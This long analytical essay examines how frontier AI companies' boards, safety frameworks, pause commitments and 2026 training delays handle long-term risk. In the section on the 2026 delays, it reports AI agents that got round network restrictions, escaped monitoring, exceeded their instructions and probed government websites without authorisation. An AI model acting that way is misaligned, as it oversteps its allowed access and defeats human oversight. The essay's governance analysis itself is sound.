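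In 2026 Amazon excluded from its proxy statement a shareholder proposal for a report on whether its AI sales matched its published principles (PRI, *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*). It excluded nine of thirteen proposals in total, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary*, and put the other four to a vote (Amazon, 2026). Five investor groups then urged shareholders to vote against four directors whom they blamed for the exclusions (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals*, 2026). One was Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng gives Amazon's board the technical knowledge that Anthropic's safety committee lacks, but a director can understand AI well and still think long-term risk deserves little time.

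Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* reports that shareholders rejected the proposals that reached the May meeting. Workers' advocates had also prepared a floor resolution, United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution 2026* (2026), which called for an independent council, made up mainly of hourly workers, to review Amazon's use of AI in areas such as hiring, scheduling and dismissal.

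Microsoft's shareholders considered six outside proposals in December 2025, and Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* lists three that dealt directly with AI: oversight of data use, ethics in training data, and AI tools for oil and gas production. At Meta's 2026 meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on AI data. The board replied that its audit and privacy committee already oversaw the matter and that another report would be redundant.

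In these requests, investors raise privacy, human rights, jobs, misinformation and the environment, but do not ask directors to examine loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. One reason may be that a pension fund has to justify a proposal by its effect on the company's value, and can point to fines and lawsuits over data. Even if the investors had won everything they asked for, boards could still have left long-term risk off their agendas.

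### Chinese developers

Two Chinese developers of frontier models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The exchange's rules require annual reports to give each director's attendance at board and committee meetings. DeepSeek, which was still private when the other two listed, had no such duty. US rules require a company to name only the directors who miss more than a quarter of their meetings, so outsiders can track individual directors' attendance more closely at Zhipu than at Alphabet. Zhipu also signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, which ask companies to assign internal responsibility and enough resources for managing severe risks.

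## Who decides under the published safety frameworks, and how outsiders rate them

The international commitments that Zhipu signed in Seoul in May 2024 also led developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve. A framework can reveal more about leaders than a committee charter can, because it covers who tests particular models, who sees the results and who may release them.

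An imagined case makes the companies easier to compare. A few weeks before a launch, testers find that a new model can do the work of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new biological weapon, so a well-funded team with access to it would no longer need to recruit one. Nobody has misused the model yet, and sales staff have already promised it to customers.

### The decision at Anthropic

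The model would cross one of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic assesses such dangers in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The report goes through four steps:

1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
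2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and trustees therefore learn of an ordinary decision after Amodei and the officer have made it. The board could still reverse it, but withdrawing a model that customers already use is much harder than holding one back. Sending directors the internal feedback is a good rule because it lets them at least see what the staff objected to. Campos and colleagues warned that managers leave out bad news as they report upwards.

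Risk Reports don't come out with each launch, so the imagined model could easily be ready between two of them. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research. The officer still has to approve deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send these separate analyses to the board. The trustees do get regular briefings on training and test results. Directors might first read about a decision to use a model internally in the next Risk Report, where Anthropic has to judge whether the decision still seems reasonable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment, so the gap is more about who is told of the decision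 than whether anyone checks the model.

The procedure changes if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers, and the board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. For example, if two competitors already sold models with the same knowledge of biological weapons, Amodei might argue that withholding Anthropic's model would protect almost nobody. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. A second check is sensible here because any company in a race can use its competitors' models to justify releasing its own.

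But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", and it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two people who would lose the final say may therefore be the ones who decide whether the rule applies. Sharma wants investors to ask who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. He also proposes requiring anyone who overrides a pause to record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't wait until afterwards to explain the decision.

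### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer's other duties include reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy, making sure the work has enough resources and handling reports of possible breaches. The contract reviews give the officer a say in commercial decisions long before a launch. For instance, the officer could object to a contract that promised the imagined model to a customer by a fixed date.

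The officer is much less independent than the chief risk officer that Campos and colleagues recommend. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His knowledge of the models makes him hard to mislead about a test result, but as a founder who helps lead the research, he also has much to gain from a successful release. In the earlier worked example, *b* would therefore be high for both of the people who decide. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between them.

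Employees can bypass both of them by reporting possible breaches anonymously. At least one of the executives who receive these reports must not work under the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, and at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. OpenAI's agreement with California gives its staff no comparable channel to directors. For the imagined model, the anonymous channel could matter more than the formal steps, since a tester who thought Amodei had ignored the result could use it to report him.

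### The decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, the hypothetical model would go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. The group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Altman or someone he designates makes the decision and may reject the recommendation. The foundation's safety committee can then halt the release.

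Both companies leave the ordinary decision to the chief executive, though Anthropic's Amodei has to share it with an officer and OpenAI's Altman only has to hear advice. However, OpenAI's written rules let its directors stop a particular model, while Anthropic's policy requires its directors' approval only when marginal risk is important to the case.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over who does the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Who does the testing matters because the advisory group, Altman and the committee can only judge the evidence that testers give them.

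OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, which Constantin described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), has so far appeared in pieces:

- On September 28, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model improves by trial and error.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify it.
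- By November 18, when it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. It could also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These reviews should alert someone to the imagined model's abilities before employees start using it. That is an improvement, because the safety committee's clearest power covers only releases. But the final decision on release seems to have stayed with Altman or his designee, according to the account Stokel-Walker published on November 19.

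OpenAI also has a companion document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the companion depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Outsiders may have to read both to learn which rule applied to a particular model.

### The decision at Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who decides. The company tests its models against alert thresholds set to give warning before a capability becomes dangerous. If a model reaches the dangerous level, staff write a safety case, and the company generally releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, is one of the bodies involved in such reviews.

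Having a council decide makes it harder for one enthusiastic executive to get a model released, but it also makes responsibility harder to trace. If a release went badly, outsiders would know that Amodei had approved it at Anthropic or Altman at OpenAI, but at Google DeepMind they might not know whom to ask.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | In-house specialists | In-house testers, then the Safety Advisory Group | In-house testers |
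| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee | An internal governance body |
| Oversees from above | Board and trust, which hear after an ordinary decision | Safety and Security Committee | Alphabet's board, through reports from management |
| Can reverse the decision | Board | Safety and Security Committee | Senior executives or Alphabet's board |

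### What happened to the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards in place. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 allowed temporary measures when the company could not install the required safeguards immediately, but only if those measures reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Leaders who learned about the imagined model would have faced the fairly narrow question of whether its safeguards met the standard, and would have had to delay the model if they did not.

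Earlier revisions had already reduced the board's role. In October 2024 Anthropic gave up on having directors approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance, because its best tests changed too often. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work, and disclosed that staff had finished one round three days late. Both explanations are reasonable, but each change gave managers more discretion and directors less to check.

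On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. So the company now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A pause by one company could well achieve little, but any developer could make the same argument,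 and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Some people who had relied on the promise felt misled. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy in almost every conversation as an explicit commitment and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, all involving a "highly capable" model. It will delay if it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risk and if its own protections fall short of theirs.

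Neither promise would cover the imagined model, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" only by the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross the threshold for designing new biological weapons without triggering either promise. Even if a model does automate research, both promises no longer apply if a single careless competitor is close behind. By Anthropic's argument, a pause would achieve the least in that situation, but leaders would also be under the most pressure not to pause.

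Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other cases, and it states in its policy that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. A busy chief executive could in principle have relied on the rule in the old promise, but Amodei and the officer now have to decide whether to pause by weighing benefits, risks and what competitors are doing. This takes much more of the attention that theory predicts will be scarce.

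In April 2026 the trustees gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. The board has to approve every change to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, so its directors dealt with catastrophic risk at least five times, though some of those approvals may have taken only a few minutes.

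Anthropic also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for safety that it shares with the board, the trust and all full-time employees. It hopes the goals will advance work that "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". That is close to an admission that the theory of neglected, hard-to-measure work applies to Anthropic too. The company will grade itself on the goals, but they are not hard commitments.

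OpenAI has also loosened its promises. Its first framework, in December 2023, barred it from releasing a model that it still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards, and from further developing one that it still rated "critical". The April 2025 revision replaced these limits with a requirement for sufficient safeguards. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI acknowledged the change publicly and kept its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The revision has no equivalent to Anthropic's rule that directors must approve when competitors are the reason for going ahead.

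### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In safety documentation dated November 9 for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

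The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a model and the other a trend, but together they leave it unclear how the company would decide. The promises to delay apply to models that cross the threshold, as does one of the policy's requirements for outside review, which covers Risk Reports whose public version omits important information. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the "highly capable" standard a very high bar. A forecast about the company's general pace might not trigger any of these rules until Anthropic links it to a particular model. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

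The threshold is also hard to measure. It requires AI progress to run at double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9-fold. Double that rate means two such years in one:

9² = 81-fold.

In its August report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In the example, that would be

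9^1.97 ≈ 76-fold.

The difference between 76 and 81 is surely smaller than the error in any measurement of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Reasonable people could have decided either way, so the outcome depends heavily on the inclinations of whoever decides.

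Outsiders can check even less of a decision that rests on forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to Zinner, the material METR could not communicate in a related assessment included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that such details could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern, but the restriction leaves the public with the conclusion and little of the evidence.

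Directors also face a timing problem. On November 2, Anthropic added to its filing that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A Risk Report every three to six months is frequent by ordinary board standards, but if the pace of progress doubles, three months would bring as much change as six used to.

### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, following the framework of Campos and colleagues. For each score they recorded the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

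Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment among its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median | With every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
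| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 55-point gap in risk governance is the most relevant to leaders because they could close it most quickly. Low scores for analysis are partly a scientific problem, since nobody yet knows how to measure precisely the risk of losing control of a model. But a company can appoint a risk officer, set up internal audit or give a committee written duties without new science, as other industries have done for decades.

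None of the twelve companies combined strong board oversight with a strong executive risk officer. On board oversight, OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 25%, while nine companies scored 10% or less. On having an executive risk officer, Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The median score for having a risk officer was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

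Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them, which makes a director's job much harder. A board that has only agreed to avoid "unacceptable" risk has to argue about what the word means, probably with a launch date approaching, instead of asking whether a model exceeds an agreed limit, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack.

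SaferAI found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. It also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

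These scores rate written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match practice. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was any good, and that scoring involves judgement. OpenAI's 90% reflects its committee's strong written powers, but not the members' overlapping board seats or the committee's apparent lack of staff. Anthropic's 25% probably understates its directors' independence, because the trust's right to elect most of them comes from the company's charter, not its safety framework.

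The benchmark is also partly SaferAI's own work, since Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the study and the framework behind it. A company that manages risk well but differently from the framework could score low, so the comparison between companies deserves more attention than the absolute percentages. The 54% is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, because every practice counted in it was already in use at one developer or another.

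The December 2025 scores could easily mislead someone comparing Anthropic and OpenAI today, because both companies have changed a good deal since the study. Anthropic has rewritten its framework, weakened the pause commitment and given the trust its powers over outside review. It has a board safety and risk committee, but it disclosed the committee in its share filing and does not mention it in version 3.4 of its policy. Anthropic might therefore get little credit for the committee in a new study that used the same method. OpenAI has added reviews before internal use, which its old framework did not contain.

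### The AI Safety Index and evaluators inside the company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment, the AI Safety Index. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about practices outside the frameworks. A panel of independent experts reviews the evidence and gives each company letter grades, including one for governance and accountability. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could escape human control.

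A panel can consider factors that SaferAI's method leaves out, such as a company's legal structure or its treatment of whistleblowers. But a letter grade is harder to check than a score with a quotation attached, and experts may disagree about how much a trust or a committee should count. The July 2025 grades also predate OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's new policy.

Neither rating can show whether leaders follow their own procedures. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside firm to check this about once a year, but only for the main procedural commitments, not the quality of the decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes going further by letting outside evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to do. Such an evaluator could find out whether the testers' doubts about a model reached Amodei before he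 approved it, and whether the board received the internal criticism along with his decision. The public would benefit only if the evaluator were free to publish the findings.

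## What companies have spent and delayed for long-term risk

It costs a company far more to give chips to safety researchers, move engineers off the next product or leave a training run idle than to publish a safety framework, so these choices are better evidence of what leaders care about. But an expensive choice shows concern for long-term risk only if leaders without that concern would have chosen differently, and outsiders usually have to guess whether they would have. Some commitments also cost much less than they first appear to.

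### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, an unusually specific commitment for work that no customer was paying for.

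The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that OpenAI's total then tripled every year. Over four years the company would have

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

If the team received 20 units every year, it would get 80 in all, or 2% of the total. In the fourth year it would get 20 of 2,700 units, or 0.7%. If the promise meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get 0.5% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team a rapidly shrinking share of its resources.

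OpenAI apparently did not keep its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said it had never been clear how OpenAI would calculate the figure. Most of this comes from anonymous sources who sympathised with the team, but Leike also wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

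Leike and Sutskever both resigned that month. Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence of neglect, because he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier and said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

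OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members into other research groups. OpenAI said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. That reasoning has some merit, because the people who build a model can easily ignore a separate team. But the change also made the 20% promise almost impossible to check, because there was no longer a team whose computing power anyone could count.

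### The teams that came after

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment work and three months later left for Anthropic, where Leike had also gone. Schulman said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. His account is some evidence against Leike's, since he no longer needed to please OpenAI's leaders.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. Miles Brundage, who led the team and was resigning, wrote that neither was ready and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about them, they were paying attention to what Ocasio calls an "issue" but not to an "answer", meaning a way to address it.

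OpenAI had a Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission among staff and the public, from September 2024 to February 2026. The company then moved the team's handful of members to other work, made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", and described the change as routine reorganisation.

The Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic capabilities, has been less stable. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to another research job at OpenAI in July 2024. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and in February 2026 he hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The salary suggests that OpenAI took the post seriously, but the equity fits badly with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a fixed salary is better for such a post. Five months later, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded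 the team, which OpenAI disputes.

This turnover makes it hard for any group to build the experience and standing to win an argument with a product team. But it does not prove that OpenAI does less safety work than it did in 2023. In September 2026, long after Superalignment ended, the company held back a finished model because its researchers were worried about it.

### The delays of 2026

Developers stopped or slowed work at least four times between August and November 2026.

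| Company and date | What it delayed | Reason it gave | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some work on Astra; about two weeks of reinforcement learning; its largest training run | Astra's possible critical cyber ability; the Hugging Face attack | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Agents that exceeded their instructions | OpenAI, in written statements |
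| OpenAI, announced September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| Anthropic, November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | Dario Amodei, chief executive |

OpenAI's August slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, both of which the company named in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

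OpenAI's second pause began after another escape. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that on September 20 an agent built to look up information got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run that had produced the behaviour. Abandoning a run is a clearer sacrifice than pausing one, because the company loses the computing power it has already used.

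*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (KQED) and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) link OpenAI's pause in training to a wider set of incidents in which agents visited government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and did so after eleven days. ChatGPT and the company's other public products kept running throughout, so the pause cost it little immediate revenue.

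The pause was still in effect when OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This is probably OpenAI's best example, because customers would have valued the persistence. But the timing made the decision easier, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

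OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down. In early September, demand for Astra left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At the same time, Altman told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). If OpenAI could use some of the training chips idled by a pause to serve customers, pausing would have cost less than it seemed.

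Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on November 30, before its next model had any comparable public failure. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He also wrote that the company might extend the delay beyond January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

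A pause is stronger evidence that a company's leaders care about long-term risk when no incident preceded it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 50% chance that the leaders care. After a public disaster, leaders who care would pause 95% of the time, and those who don't would pause 80% of the time because they fear lawsuits and regulators. Seeing a pause would then raise the observer's estimate to only 54%. Without an incident, if leaders who care would pause 30% of the time and those who don't would pause 5% of the time, a pause would raise the estimate to 86%.

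That reasoning assumes the company gave something up. Commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum user, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one generation of models and be using its computing power to refine them, as it would have done anyway. If leaders who didn't care would describe such a gap as a safety delay 20% of the time, the 86% falls to 60%. Another commenter replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work, which a natural gap in training would not explain.

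Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The rise may have had other causes, since rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. If investors did like the delay, it is weaker evidence of principle, but it is also good news, because a chief executive whom the market rewards for caution is more likely to be cautious again. The company had also just completed its record share offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford to wait.

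The public explanations leave the directors' part in these decisions unclear. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the delay, without saying who took part. He is a director as well as chief executive, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions no role for the board or the trust. Beaumont's report on GPT-6.1 attributes the decision to OpenAI and the concerns to its researchers, and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may well have been involved, but the two formal delays that Kolter described in court in May cannot have been any of the delays discussed here, because he testified three months before the first one.

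### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data, may have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts the median postponement at only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research. Researchers can still improve algorithms and existing models while pretraining waits, so the company may recover most of the lost time.

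Both claims can be right, because a company may lose much of its lead by delaying without making the world much safer. The estimate also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hopes for. Two days of extra time are worth very little, but a six-week delay could be worth a lot if engineers use it to make the model much harder to steal. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to guard its models against theft. The number of flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were, but the clusters are a lasting improvement.

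Anthropic's other new rule, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is a small first step against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. Lifland describes what the same forecasting model predicts for different waiting periods.

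| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI speeds up AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also hold only if a company keeps to the rule throughout the period when breaking it would be most tempting, and Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment. Lifland and his colleagues welcome the experiment but consider even 90 days too short, because they think making superintelligent AI safe would take many years.

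Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. This seems fair, though the November delay goes further than Mowshowitz expected a month earlier, when he took Anthropic's share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own.

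### How much of a company works on safety

A company's regular spending should be a steadier guide to how much attention it gives long-term risk than a single decision to delay, which can depend on events. But the best public figures are incomplete, and each measures something different.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 16 people at OpenAI in August 2024, down from about 30 | Staff working mainly on the safety of very advanced AI, as a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated for Fortune |
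| About 20% extra computing power at OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning |
| About 150 people at Anthropic, by September 2026 | Product engineers moved to security and reliability |
| Dozens of people at Anthropic, then more than 100 others, autumn 2026 | Staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI over its approach to safety and now leads the AI Futures Project, so he is well informed but not neutral. The two rows on Anthropic may overlap. Nolan reports that the people in the last row came mainly from teams that build models and included several senior leaders, which makes the move a bigger sacrifice than hiring newcomers. But Amodei described only the first few dozen transfers as indefinite. If the others return to their old teams in January, Anthropic will have made a six-week effort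 rather than a lasting change of priorities.

OpenAI's monitoring figure is close to the number in its 2023 promise, but the promise was for research into controlling future systems, while the monitoring covers current ones and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A 20% overhead adds 20 units of computing power to a run that needs 100, so monitoring uses about 17% of the run's total. It applies only to certain runs, so its share of all the company's computing power must be smaller. Its advantage over the 2023 promise is that it grows as training grows.

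The share of a company's employees who work on safety can depend heavily on how safety is defined. In a hypothetical company with 4,000 employees, 60 study how to keep control of future models, 40 test for dangerous abilities such as weapons design, 200 protect the company's systems from intruders, and 300 deal with everyday misuse such as fraud and abusive content. The safety share is 1.5% if only the first group counts and 15% if all four do.

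| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on control | 60 | 1.5% |
| Also testers of dangerous abilities | 100 | 2.5% |
| Also security engineers | 300 | 7.5% |
| Also staff handling everyday misuse | 600 | 15% |

The company could truthfully report any of the four percentages. If technical employees make up half its workforce, it could also double each figure by counting safety staff as a share of technical employees only. Security staff are the hardest to classify. Guarding the weights reduces long-term risk because the company can't control a stolen model, but any company would want to guard its most valuable property even if it ignored that risk.

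Shares of spending are also hard to interpret because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. To be more credible, a company could publish how many people and how much computing power it devotes to work it would drop if it cared only about sales. Outsiders would still have to trust its judgement about which work qualifies, but they could track the figures from year to year.

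### Can a company afford to wait?

A board might want to delay a launch but find that the company can't afford to. Sharma proposes that before a company approves a launch, its finance chief should model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash, financial forecasts and pay. He calls this "a stress test, not a universal standard".

To apply the test, suppose a company has $20 billion in cash. Its existing products bring in $4 billion a month, and it expects a new model to add $1 billion a month. If the launch slips, the company loses 5% of its existing sales to competitors and pays $0.5 billion in refunds to customers who were promised the model. It has already reserved its computing power, so its computing bills stay the same.

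| Over 90 days, in billions of dollars (all invented) | Launch on time | Launch 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing products | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Revenue from the new model | 3.0 | 0 |
| Computing bills | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Other costs | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Refunds | 0 | −0.5 |
| Change in cash | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| Cash at the end | 21.5 | 17.4 |

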